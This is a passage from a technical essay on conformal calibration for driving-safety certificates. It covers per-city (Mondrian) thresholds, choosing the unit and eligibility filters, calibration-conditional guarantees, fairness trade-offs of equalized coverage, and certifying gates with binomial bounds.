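Splitting the data can restore the symmetry. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) gives each stage in a chain of gates its own fold of data and calibrates that stage's threshold on the units in the fold that passed the earlier stages. The earlier gates are already fixed by then, so they define a group whose membership depends only on the unit itself.

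Suppose a user wants a guarantee for a group defined by its outcome, such as "close calls", meaning sessions in which the realized margin fell below 1 m. The proof above allows g to depend on the outcome, so close calls inherit exchangeability from the pool without a further assumption. But at planning time, nobody knows whether the new drive will be a close call, so nobody knows which threshold to use.

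The solution is to test each possible outcome against the threshold of the group it would belong to. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* and Angelopoulos and colleagues both build their sets this way. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 m for close calls and 0.5 m for all other sessions, and the predicted margin is 3 m. A realized margin of 1 m or more stays in the set if it is at least 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 m. A realized margin below 1 m stays in if it is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 m. The set therefore runs from 0.5 m up to 1 m and from 2.5 m upward, and the certified lower bound on the margin is 0.5 m.

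Covering close calls makes the certificate smaller for every drive with that predicted margin, including drives that turn out uneventful. It also requires enough close calls in the calibration set. At alpha = 0.10, fewer than nine close calls give an infinite threshold, so every margin below 1 m stays in the set and no drive gets a finite certificate.

### A city with no calibration drives

If the deployment expands to a fourth city, there are no local scores for computing a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold of an empty group to infinity, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes it useless. Pooled exchangeability doesn't help either, because the calibration drives came only from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a drive that is certain to come from another city isn't exchangeable with them.

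An issuer could instead assume that the cities themselves are exchangeable, as if all four came from one population of cities. Hierarchical conformal methods such as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) use this kind of assumption. It is much stronger than assuming that drives within a city are exchangeable, and three cities are very little data for it. The new city has a one in four chance of being the hardest of the four, and its scores could then be arbitrarily larger than any seen so far. Without further assumptions, no finite bound can guarantee more than 75% coverage. A 90% guarantee would need at least nine calibration cities, however many drives each one has.

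### Choosing the unit

All of this assumes that the issuer has chosen the right unit. Planning decisions within a session are dependent, so treating them as separate units would greatly exaggerate the amount of data. In Chang and Ahmed's simulated replanning test, the software's 5,409 planning decisions came from 50 scenarios in only 30 drive sessions. With 30 units, the smallest alpha that gives a finite threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%. Counting each decision as a unit would seem to allow an alpha of about 0.02%. When Chang and Ahmed compared the two planners statistically, they resampled whole sessions.

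Scoring a session by its worst moment, as Chang and Ahmed do, requires calibration and deployment sessions to select their planning moments in the same way. In the main experiment, each session supplied one moment, so the corrections apply to one moment per drive. They don't cover a car that issues certificates at many moments, because each additional moment is another chance for the bound to fail. To cover the whole session, the issuer has to calibrate on the maximum over all the moments the car will certify.

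The choice of unit also limits which groups make sense, because the label has to belong to the unit. A session takes place in one city, but it may contain a left turn, a merge and two pedestrian crossings. For a guarantee about pedestrian crossings, the issuer can keep the sessions with at least one crossing and score each by its worst moment at a crossing. Because this rule is fixed, the sessions kept are still exchangeable. For a session with crossings, the probability that the bound holds at all of them is then at least 1 − alpha.

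A bound that holds in 90% of sessions can still fail at more than 10% of crossings. Suppose nine sessions have two crossings each and the bound always holds, while a tenth session has 18 crossings and the bound fails at every one. The bound then fails in 10% of sessions but at 50% of crossings. A user who cares about the share of crossings where the bound holds needs a different score, or a calibration that weights sessions by their number of crossings.

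Sometimes even the session is too small a unit. If a fleet records ten sessions a day in the same weather, sessions from one day may resemble each other more than they resemble a session from next month. Chang and Ahmed describe their 300 sessions as independent. An issuer who can't defend independence for a new dataset can use the day as the unit and score each day by its worst session. At ten sessions a day, 150 sessions would become 15 units. That is still enough for a finite threshold at alpha = 0.10, but the threshold would be the 15th-ranked score, which is the largest.

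### Eligibility filters

An eligibility filter, such as Chang and Ahmed's requirement that a moving road user be nearby, is another fixed rule. If the unfiltered sessions are exchangeable, the sessions that pass are too, so the filter adds no assumption. But it changes the population the guarantee covers. Chang and Ahmed assume exchangeability for the sessions that pass their eligibility rules, so "at most 10%" means at most 10% of eligible sessions.

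The excluded sessions aren't necessarily safe. On a street where the car detects nobody, a cyclist may be about to ride out from behind a parked truck. The residual counts a cyclist whom the forecast missed only if another road user was already in view, because sessions where the street looks empty never enter the calibration set. If 20% of deployment sessions fail the filter (an invented share) and the operator issues certificates for them anyway, the guarantee permits an error rate of up to 0.80 × 10% + 20% = 28% over all sessions. The operator should apply the same filter in use and withhold the certificate from sessions that fail it.

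A filter can also shift the group shares, and a pooled claim depends on the shares after filtering. If the three cities start with equal shares and half of Boston's sessions fail the filter while all other sessions pass, Boston's share falls from a third to a fifth.

Filters that use information from after planning are more troublesome. Suppose an analyst drops every calibration session whose recording breaks off during the four seconds after planning. The remaining sessions are still exchangeable with new sessions whose recordings stay complete. But at planning time there is no way to know whether a new session's recording will be complete, and so no way to know whether the certificate applies. If recordings break off more often after hard braking, the calibration set will also lack some of the most dangerous sessions.

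### Decision table

"Inherited" in the table means that exchangeability within the group follows from exchangeability of the pool, so the issuer does not need to defend a separate assumption.

| Situation | Inherited? | What the issuer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New drives match the calibration pool, and a fixed rule gives the city | Yes | Compute a threshold from that city's scores |
| A classifier trained on other data labels both calibration and new drives | Yes | Compute a threshold for each label, and define the group by the classifier's output |
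| City shares differ between calibration and deployment | No, because the pooled assumption fails | Assume exchangeability within each city and use city thresholds |
| A city's calibration drives come from another season or fleet | No | Defend the assumption that old and new drives are exchangeable, or collect new drives |
| Annotators label the calibration drives and a classifier labels the new ones | No | Run the classifier on the calibration drives too |
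| The analyst picks the group after seeing its scores | No | Recalibrate the chosen group on fresh drives |
| The outcome defines the group | Yes, but nobody knows the group at planning time | Test each possible outcome against its own group's threshold |
| The gate's cutoff comes from the same calibration scores | No | Set the cutoff on separate data, or use a method that corrects for selection |
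| The city has no calibration drives | No | Withhold the certificate, or defend exchangeability between cities |
| Several planning moments come from one session | No, because the moments are not exchangeable units | Count sessions, and score each by its worst moment |
| Sessions pass a filter that the car can apply at planning time | Yes | Apply the same filter in use, and state it in the claim |
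| Sessions fail that filter | No, because the calibration set contains none | Withhold the certificate |

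## Calibrating a city or scenario class that was fixed in advance

A pooled 90% guarantee still allows a 30% failure rate in one of three equally common cities. In general, the failure rate in a group with share pi can be as high as alpha/pi. Good pooled test results don't rule this out. With the single forecast, the true clearance fell below the certificate in only 10 of Chang and Ahmed's 150 test sessions. If all 10 were in Singapore, the failure rate there would be about 20%.

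Pooled calibration also disadvantages the easy cities. With the single forecast, it subtracts 1.43 m from every predicted margin, but when Chang and Ahmed calibrated Pittsburgh on its own, the correction was 0.15 m. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and for no women. If someone advertises its error rate as 5%, both groups have reason to complain.

### Mondrian calibration

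Mondrian calibration divides the units into separate groups and runs split conformal prediction in each. Vovk and three colleagues proposed this remedy in 2003 and named it after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases consist of separate rectangles.

1. Before looking at any calibration score, fix the rule that assigns units to groups.
2. Sort the calibration units into their groups, and let n_g be the number in group g.
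3. In each group, compute the rank k_g and the threshold q_g as in split conformal prediction, using only that group's n_g scores.
4. For a new unit, find its group and use that group's threshold.

If the units in group g are exchangeable with a new unit from that group, the rank argument gives

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q_g | G = g) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Without ties, the coverage also exceeds 1 − alpha by less than 1/(n_g + 1), so it is close to 1 − alpha in every large group. Alpha can differ between groups. Vovk gives the example of spam filters, where losing a genuine email does more harm than letting a junk message through, so the two kinds of message can have different allowed error rates.

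The groups need separate thresholds but can share one model. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, prove that the guarantee holds whether one model is trained on all groups or each group has its own. They add that joint training may give tighter intervals because the model learns from every group's data. For the driving certificate, Singapore can therefore use a forecast trained in all three cities and needs local drives only to set its threshold. The method also needs no special software. Users can split their data by group and run the ordinary procedure on each part, according to *Conditional Conformal Prediction* in the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library.

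### How many units a group needs

The threshold is finite only if k_g is at most n_g, which requires at least 1/alpha − 1 units per group, or 9 at alpha = 0.10, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. At alpha = 0.10, the threshold for a group with 9 to 18 units is its largest score, so one unusual drive can set the correction for a whole city. Splitting 150 calibration sessions by three cities and seven scenario classes leaves an average of about seven sessions per cell, which is too few for a finite threshold at alpha = 0.10.

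Nine units are enough for the guarantee, but the guarantee averages over calibration draws, and with only nine units the coverage varies a lot from draw to draw. If the group's scores are continuous and the units are independent, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where n is the number of calibration scores and the threshold q_g is the k-th smallest. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score from the group is at most s, so that the threshold's coverage is F(q_g). Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q_g) is the k-th smallest of these, which has this Beta distribution whatever F is.

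To find the chance that coverage is below some level c, count the calibration scores that lie below the point covering a fraction c of the population. Coverage is below c exactly when at least k of the n scores do, so

P(coverage < c) = P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ k).

With 50 units and alpha = 0.10, the rank is 46 and the distribution is Beta(46, 5). Its mean is 46/51, or 90.2%, and its standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. The chance of coverage below 85% is 11%. Nine units and 150 units look like this by comparison:

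| Calibration units | Rank | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage in the worst 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% | below 71.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% | below 82.6% |
| 150 | 136 | 90.1% | 2.4 points | 2.8% | below 85.8% |

Replacing one pooled threshold with three city thresholds gives each city its own guarantee, but each threshold is calibrated on only a third of the data. As a result, the chance that a given city's coverage is below 85% is about four times the chance for the pool, and the chance that at least one of the three cities is below 85% is 30%.

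### One passenger and a fleet

Whether this spread matters depends on how often the user relies on the same threshold. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) discusses this for a system that warns drivers of danger. The authors calibrate only on dangerous situations, so that the system misses at most a chosen share of them. With 30 recorded dangerous situations, they can guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%. Thirty cases are too few to certify that miss rate with high confidence, because a system that misses 5% of dangers has a 21% chance of catching all 30.

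Luo and colleagues argue that the averaged guarantee is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely have more than one collision and so has little reason to care whether failures cluster. Clustering does matter to a company with a large fleet, which could have many failures at once. Luo and colleagues are concerned with dependence between test situations, and they found that failures weren't highly correlated in two real driving datasets.

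A shared threshold makes failed bounds cluster even when the drives are independent. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 drives in one city with a threshold calibrated on 50 sessions. The expected number of failed bounds is about 980, averaged over calibration draws. But the operator has only one draw, and in 11% of draws the expected number is above 1,500. The clustering does not change the risk for a passenger who takes a single drive, which is 9.8% averaged over the draws.

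A fleet operator should therefore ask for a *calibration-conditional guarantee*, which holds with probability at least 1 − delta for the calibration set actually drawn. The issuer gets it by using the smallest rank k for which P(Binomial(n, 1 − alpha) ≥ k) is at most delta. With 50 sessions, alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05, that is rank 49 instead of 46, which reduces the share of draws with coverage below 90% from 43% to 3.4%. Average coverage rises to 96%, so most draws give a larger correction than the operator needs.

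### Making the claim for every group at once

The averaged guarantee already holds for each city, and a new drive belongs to only one city, so the number of cities doesn't matter unless a claim covers several of them together. If someone wants the bounds for three new drives, one per city, to all hold with 90% probability, the issuer can calibrate each city at alpha/3, where alpha is 0.1. The failure probabilities then add up to at most alpha. This requires at least 29 sessions per city.

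For the calibration-conditional claim, the issuer divides delta by the number of groups K. If each group's threshold has at most a delta/K probability of too little coverage, the probability that any of them does is at most delta. With three cities of 50 sessions each and delta = 0.05, the limit for each city is 1.67%. Rank 49 is no longer enough, because it gives too little coverage in 3.4% of draws, so every city has to use its largest score. Coverage is then at least 90% in all three cities in more than 98% of draws.

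The smallest group sizes that allow a finite threshold are:

| alpha | Averaged guarantee | Calibration-conditional, one group, delta = 0.05 | Calibration-conditional, three groups at once, delta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 29 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 408 |

The chance that even the largest score covers too little is (1 − alpha)ⁿ, and the last two columns come from requiring this to be at most delta or delta/3. With 30 sessions in a city, an issuer can give a passenger a 95% bound but a fleet operator only a 90% bound.

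### What the theorems add

Vovk proves the binomial formula, and shows that for continuous scores no smaller delta is possible. He also gives a simpler version: with probability at least 1 − delta, the error rate is at most

alpha + √(ln(1/delta) / (2n)).

The simple formula gives a loose bound for small groups. With 50 units, alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05, it limits the error rate to only 27.3%, while the exact binomial formula limits it to 17.4%. Some issuers might subtract the square-root term from alpha to get a guarantee at the original level. Even with 150 units, that leaves an error level of 0.00007 and an infinite threshold, whereas the exact formula gives a finite threshold at rank 142. There's little reason to use the simple formula when a computer can evaluate the exact one.

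Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a bound whose excess over alpha shrinks roughly like √(alpha(1 − alpha)/n), so a small alpha gives a small excess. At alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05, the excess with 1,000 units is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Vovk's simple formula. With 50 units, Duchi's bound has the larger excess, at 21 points compared with 17 for Vovk's.

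Duchi's result for groups is more useful here. For d groups, he fits all the thresholds in one quantile regression, which for separate groups amounts to taking each group's own quantile. With high probability, the error rate in every group is at most alpha plus a constant times

√(alpha(d log n + t) / (pi·n)) + (d log n + t) / (pi·n),

where n is the total number of units and a larger t gives more confidence. The product pi·n is the number of calibration units that the group can expect to have. A city with 10% of the drives therefore learns about as slowly as if it had only a tenth of the data, even though the regression uses all of it. Duchi also shows that no threshold method of this kind can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. Because he doesn't give a value for the constant, the formula describes how the error shrinks but can't supply a number for a certificate.

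An issuer with few drives may want to use every drive for both training and calibration, which several conformal methods allow. *Full conformal prediction* refits the model for every possible outcome of the new unit, and *jackknife+* refits it once for each training unit, leaving that unit out. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that neither method can guarantee calibration-conditional coverage without further assumptions. They construct training algorithms for which coverage is close to zero in nearly a fraction alpha of the draws, even though the average guarantee holds. These algorithms are artificial, and at alpha = 0.10 the bound is uninformative below about 38,000 units. I think the result is a reason not to claim the stronger guarantee for these methods, but much weaker evidence that they fail in practice.

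Bian and Barber prove a guarantee for *CV+*, which refits the model once per fold of the data, but only at an error rate of about 2·alpha. With ten folds of 1,000 units each, alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is 30%. Split conformal prediction has a much better guarantee, but the data it uses for calibration can't be used for training.

None of these results estimates the probability of a crash. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) explains why reading them that way is a mistake when scores can only be 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). Suppose 12% of drives in a city end in contact, and the issuer sets the threshold at the 49th smallest of 50 calibration scores to get 90% coverage with 95% confidence. If at most one calibration drive ended in contact, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set is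 "no contact". Otherwise the threshold is 1 and the set contains both outcomes, so it is always correct but gives the user no information.

With a 12% contact rate, the set is "no contact" in only 1.3% of draws, so the guarantee holds easily. But in each of those draws, the set is wrong for 12% of drives. An issuer who sees "no contact" can't conclude with 95% confidence that the contact rate is below 10%, because the 95% includes all the draws with an uninformative set. Drawing that conclusion would be the same mistake as reading a joint guarantee as a selection-conditional one.

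Coppola and Mazo find this reasoning in three 2024 works on verifying controllers and autonomous systems. They also criticize one of those works for computing the coverage level from the calibration data, when the theorem requires fixing it in advance. For a yes-or-no event, they recommend a binomial confidence interval such as Clopper-Pearson. If none of 50 independent drives ends in contact, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the contact rate is 5.8%. With one contact, it is 9.1%. Chang and Ahmed's scores are in metres, so their thresholds are informative, but they bound the error in the clearance.

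### The three cities

Chang and Ahmed split each city's 100 sessions into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, which is Mondrian calibration with three groups. At alpha = 0.10 and with no buffer, they found:

| City | Correction, single forecast | Coverage | Acceptance rate | Correction, CVaR worst 10% | Coverage | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.66 m | 88% | 88% | 0.24 m | 98% | 90% |
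| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 92% | 92% | 0.03 m | 96% | 90% |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 94% | 60% | 0.02 m | 98% | 88% |

Boston's 88% coverage is below the 90% target, but it is no evidence against the method. The bound failed in 6 of 50 test sessions, and chance can raise that count if the calibration draw produces a low threshold or the test sessions are unusually hard. With both sources of variation included, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a valid procedure gives coverage of 88% or less up to 37% of the time. With three cities, the chance that at least one of them does so can be as high as 75%. Singapore's 94% is likewise weak evidence that its threshold is too cautious.

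Singapore's correction is the fifth largest of its 50 calibration scores, so the margin was overestimated by 2.70 m or more in at least five sessions. Chang and Ahmed attribute the large correction to several residuals this large in this split. In 90% of draws, the fifth largest of 50 scores lies between the 83rd and 96th percentiles of the city's scores. If Singapore's scores rise steeply in that range, another split could give a very different correction.

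The acceptance rate is 60% because, with the correction, the gate accepts only trajectories with a predicted margin of at least 2.70 m. The joint guarantee also holds within each city, so dividing 10% by the city's acceptance rate gives a rough ceiling on the unsafe share of its certified trajectories. This ceiling is 17% for Singapore and 11% for Pittsburgh.

Separate thresholds did not make the gate less useful overall. Across the three cities, it accepted 120 of 150 test trajectories, or 80%, compared with 68.7% for the pooled threshold. The two experiments used different test sessions, so the comparison is loose, but the increase makes sense because Singapore's large errors no longer make the gate stricter in Boston and Pittsburgh.

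Chang and Ahmed describe the table as a diagnostic of how calibration behaves in small samples, not as a ranking of how difficult the cities are. The CVaR columns support this reading, since Singapore has the largest correction with the single forecast but the smallest with CVaR, where Boston has the largest. The averaged guarantee for each city holds for the recorded drives, but it would be of limited use to an operator who has only one split, because there is a 30% chance that at least one city's coverage is below 85%. An operator who wanted 95% confidence in all three cities would need to use each city's largest score as its correction, and with the single forecast that would probably cut Singapore's acceptance rate further.

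### Separate thresholds for fog and night

The need for separate thresholds is clearer with weather, because fog can last for a whole drive. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated an object detector separately in fog, rain, sand and snow. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports the object if its score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms.

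Their loss is the fraction of objects missed in an image, and the aim is to keep its expected value at or below alpha. For each kind of weather, they take the highest detection threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1))·R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ alpha,

where R is the average loss over that weather's n calibration images. The term 1/(n + 1) treats the new image as if the detector had missed everything in it. It leads to the same minimum as before, 1/alpha − 1 images, but only if the detector can find every object. Taylor and colleagues report that it never finds 11% to 18% of objects at any threshold they allow. If R can't go below 18%, a budget of 20% takes at least 40 images, and a budget of 15% is impossible with any number.

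DAWN is a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather. With a 20% limit on the miss rate, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds kept the average miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

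The night-time guarantee has little practical value with this detector because a car that brakes for even a small share of 117 false alarms per image is not usable. The car also has to select the right threshold for the weather, but Taylor and colleagues could not isolate fog when they tried to classify the weather from the camera image. Grouping images by the classifier's labels would restore a guarantee, but only for images labeled fog.

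Taylor and colleagues also tried counting each missed object as equivalent to some number of false alarms and choosing thresholds to minimize the weighted total of misses and false alarms. Separate thresholds for each weather condition did no better than a single threshold, giving totals 0.98 to 1.03 times as high. Separate calibration therefore helps equalize miss rates but doesn't lower this total. These results are early, as some of their experiments are still being planned.

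### Equal coverage and unequal outcomes

When the groups consist of people, separate calibration is a question of fairness. Romano and colleagues propose *equalized coverage*, which requires prediction intervals to contain the true value equally often in every protected group, such as each sex or race. Their example is a college that predicts applicants' grades. They argue that intervals containing the true grade for 90% of each group describe the uncertainty honestly for everyone and leave the admission decision to people.

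It also shows where the model predicts poorly, because the affected group's intervals are visibly wider, and the college can respond by collecting more data. Romano and colleagues prefer this to fairness rules that require equal decision rates, because those rules often conflict with one another and can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. They acknowledge that wider intervals are a disadvantage, and describe equal coverage with equal interval lengths as a landmark of truly fair treatment.

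Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested what happens when people use the sets to make decisions. They recruited 600 participants for three classification tasks. In each task, one quarter of the participants worked without help, and the others saw prediction sets built in one of three ways, including pooled calibration and Mondrian calibration, both aiming for 90% coverage. The question was whether the sets improved people's accuracy equally for all groups shown in the data. Moving from pooled to Mondrian calibration had these effects:

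| Task | Coverage gap between groups | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

The last column gives the ratio of the largest to the smallest gain that any group got from the sets, where a gain is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose. A ratio of 1 means all groups gained equally. Mondrian calibration narrowed the coverage gap in every task but made the gains more unequal.

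Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. To raise coverage for a group on which the model performs poorly, calibration has to add labels to that group's prediction sets, and a person learns less from a long list than from a short one. Groups on which the model performs well get shorter lists and benefit more. For photos of older people, the estimated effect of the sets went from a small benefit under pooled calibration to a small harm under Mondrian calibration, though neither estimate was statistically significant. The consistent direction of the results across three tasks is more convincing than any single estimate. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage.

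Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reach the same conclusion on more datasets, using a language model in place of the human participants. They checked that the model reproduces the human result, in which Mondrian sets have a more unequal effect than pooled ones. Cresswell is a co-author, so this is a follow-up more than an independent replication. They favour calibrating by clusters of similar labels, with thresholds shared across the protected groups. This often reduces the gap in set size, but the guarantee then holds for each cluster of labels instead of each group of people.

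The main difficulty with giving up equalized coverage is that someone who relies on the set to contain the right answer is worse off in a group with low coverage, even if participants in an experiment did well with smaller sets. In the photo task, pooled calibration had the fairer effect on decisions, but its coverage differed by 11.4 points between age groups. A defender of Romano and colleagues can also say that the trials measure how people use the sets, while equalized coverage was only meant to make the stated coverage accurate for each group.

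*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) replaces equalized coverage with equal coverage for people in different groups who have the same outcome. The two requirements generally conflict. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) keeps coverage within each group as a constraint and tries to reduce finer disparities.

In the driving case, a gate acts on the certificate, so the experiments with human readers don't transfer directly, but the same tension appears in the acceptance rates. With the single forecast, each city has the same 90% guarantee, yet the gate accepts 92% of trajectories in Pittsburgh and 60% in Singapore. The operator could narrow that difference by using a smaller correction in Singapore, but passengers there would then get more certificates that overstate the clearance. I think that is the wrong trade for a safety bound. A better margin estimate makes it unnecessary. With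 CVaR, the gate accepts between 88% and 90% of trajectories in all three cities, and each city keeps its own threshold.

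## Certifying the items a gate accepts

The gate determines whether a drive is accepted, but not whether it takes place in Singapore. Whether accepted drives inherit exchangeability from the pool therefore depends on how the issuer chose the gate's cutoff. Dividing a joint bound by the acceptance rate avoids this question, but the resulting bound is often far too high. Calibrating on the accepted items usually gives a tighter bound, but the method depends on whether the issuer set the cutoff in advance, tuned it on the calibration data, or lets it vary with the other items in a batch.

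### A gate fixed in advance

If the gate's cutoff comes from separate data, the issuer can treat the accepted items like any other group and calibrate on the accepted calibration units alone. For example, if the gate accepts drives with a predicted margin of at least 2 m, and 60 of 150 calibration drives pass (invented figures), the threshold is the 55th smallest of those 60 scores. The certificate then holds for a new accepted drive with probability at least 90%.

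The cutoff has to stay where it was before calibration. If the threshold turns out to be 2.3 m, some accepted drives will get a negative certificate. Raising the cutoff to 2.3 m would exclude them, but the gate would then depend on the calibration scores, and the guarantee for accepted drives would no longer follow.

The issuer can also bound the unsafe rate among accepted items, R = P(unsafe | accepted), using a frozen gate and a fresh sample with known outcomes. If the draws are independent and the gate accepts k items, the number of unsafe items among them, x, follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability R. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the largest rate at which a count of x or lower has probability at least delta. This limit is at or above the true R with probability at least 1 − delta.

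Chang and Ahmed's 150 test sessions are a fresh sample in this sense, since they played no part in setting the gate. With CVaR at alpha = 0.10, 3 of the 131 certified sessions were unsafe, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.8%. That is half the upper limit obtained by dividing the joint bound, and it applies to the gate with the correction they actually computed. To get this limit, the issuer needs a second set of independently drawn sessions.

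### How many error-free items it takes

The best result a fresh sample can give is no unsafe items at all. If the true unsafe rate R is above alpha, the chance of that happening with k accepted items is (1 − R)ᵏ, which is less than (1 − alpha)ᵏ. The issuer can therefore certify a rate of at most alpha once (1 − alpha)ᵏ ≤ delta. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln(1/delta) / ln(1/(1 − alpha)).

At alpha = delta = 0.10, the formula gives 2.303/0.1054 = 21.9, so 22 accepted items are enough if none is unsafe. For small alpha, the formula is close to ln(1/delta)/alpha, so halving alpha roughly doubles the number of items needed. Reducing delta from 0.10 to 0.01 also only doubles it.

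Cruder bounds need much more data. Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/delta)/(2k)) to the observed rate, needs 116 error-free items for the same claim because it does not account for how little a yes-or-no error varies when its rate is low.

### Tuning the cutoff on the calibration data

People often choose the loosest cutoff at which the error rate among accepted calibration items is within budget, then report that budget as if it were guaranteed. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this with 200 calibration items and a budget of 5%, and found that the true error rate among accepted items exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The observed rate tends to be too low, as it does for a group chosen after seeing its scores.

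The simplest remedy is to divide delta by the number of candidate cutoffs, as for several cities at once. With 200 candidates, the error-free formula becomes ln(200/delta) / ln(1/(1 − alpha)), which is 72.1 at alpha = delta = 0.10. The issuer then needs 73 error-free accepted items instead of 22, about 3.3 times as many. The increase is modest because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

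If some accepted items are unsafe, the required numbers at alpha = delta = 0.10 are:

| Unsafe items among those accepted | Accepted items needed, fixed gate | Accepted items needed, search over 200 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 73 |
| 1 | 38 | 96 |
| 2 | 52 | 116 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the search needs about 380 error-free items, so, as Zhou and Wang point out, 200 calibration items can't certify even a perfect detector. In their simulation with errors in 10% of items and a 10% budget, the gate accepted 54.5% of items on average with the exact binomial bound and none with Hoeffding's. With the exact bound, it never went over budget in 100 trials. At a 5% budget, it accepted only 0.8% of items even with the exact bound, because few calibration sets had a long enough run without errors.

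The pattern was similar for a real detector of AI-generated images, where an error meant accepting a fake as real. With a 20% budget, the uncorrected search accepted 47.2% of images but went over budget in 44% of random splits. The exact bound stayed within budget in every split and accepted 10.3%. (A correction for the search doesn't help when deployment brings kinds of image that were absent from calibration.)

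The same correction applies when a reader compares a few finished gates. Chang and Ahmed's results cover six, so a reader who picks the best-looking gate should use delta/6. For 3 unsafe sessions out of 131, this raises the 95% limit from 5.8% to 7.6%. For the single forecast at alpha = 0.10, with 1 unsafe session out of 103, the limit rises from 4.5% to 6.5%.

The issuer can instead choose the cutoff on one half of the data and certify it on the other. With 200 items, the second half has 100, and the gate must accept at least 22 of them with no errors. A gate that accepts 22% of items could therefore be certified, while a search over all 200 items can't certify a gate that accepts less than about 36%. But the issuer gets only one attempt, because trying another cutoff on the second half after the first fails would again be a search.

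*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the correction by testing cutoffs in an order chosen beforehand. The issuer starts with a strict cutoff, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first failure, keeping the last cutoff that passed. The procedure can return a bad cutoff only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most delta. The starting cutoff must accept enough items to have a chance of passing.

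*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this argument for a gate that sends each input either to a complex model or to a simpler substitute. But the paper's algorithm starts with the loosest cutoff and continues past every failure until one passes. The argument doesn't cover this procedure, and the error probability can exceed delta.

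Suppose a gate scores items at random and the unsafe rate is just above 10% at every cutoff, so no cutoff should pass at alpha = 0.10. A cutoff passes if there are no unsafe items among the top 22, at most one among the top 38, or at most two among the top 52. The chance of passing the first test is 9.8%, but the chance of passing at least one of the three is about 17%. An algorithm that tries every cutoff is at least this likely to certify a bad one, although delta is 10%. The guarantee that Uddin and colleagues claim therefore requires either a correction for the search or a rule that stops at the first failure.

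### Gates too weak to certify

A budget can also be out of reach because the gate doesn't separate safe items from unsafe ones well enough. Let s be the share of all items that are safe, T the fraction of safe items that the gate accepts, and F the fraction of unsafe items that it accepts. The unsafe share of accepted items is (1 − s)F / ((1 − s)F + sT). Uddin and colleagues show that this is at most alpha exactly when

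T/F ≥ (1 − s)(1 − alpha) / (s·alpha).

When 95% of items are safe and alpha is 0.10, the gate must accept safe items at no less than 0.47 times the rate of unsafe ones, so a gate that accepts everything qualifies. In one of their experiments, 66% of inputs were safe and alpha was 0.20, so the gate had to accept safe inputs at about twice the rate of unsafe ones. It met this requirement while accepting 24% of inputs. In Jin and Candès's HIV data, only 3% of molecules are active, so a shortlist with at most 10% inactive molecules would need a gate that accepts active molecules at 291 times the rate of inactive ones.

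More calibration data won't make a weak gate strong. Zhou and Wang tested detectors of abnormal machine sounds that ranked recordings only moderately better than chance, with errors making up half the data. At budgets of 20% and below, the corrected methods accepted almost nothing, while the uncorrected search accepted a few percent and often exceeded the budget.

### Certifying risk and acceptance together

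A gate can meet its risk budget by accepting almost nothing, so a user may also want a guaranteed acceptance rate. And some losses aren't yes-or-no. The loss might be the fraction of an image that a model labels wrongly, for which the binomial formula doesn't work. Two recent methods handle both problems by treating the risk among accepted items as a ratio,

E[L | A = 1] = E[A·L] / E[A],

where L is a loss between 0 and 1, and A is 1 for accepted items and 0 for the rest.

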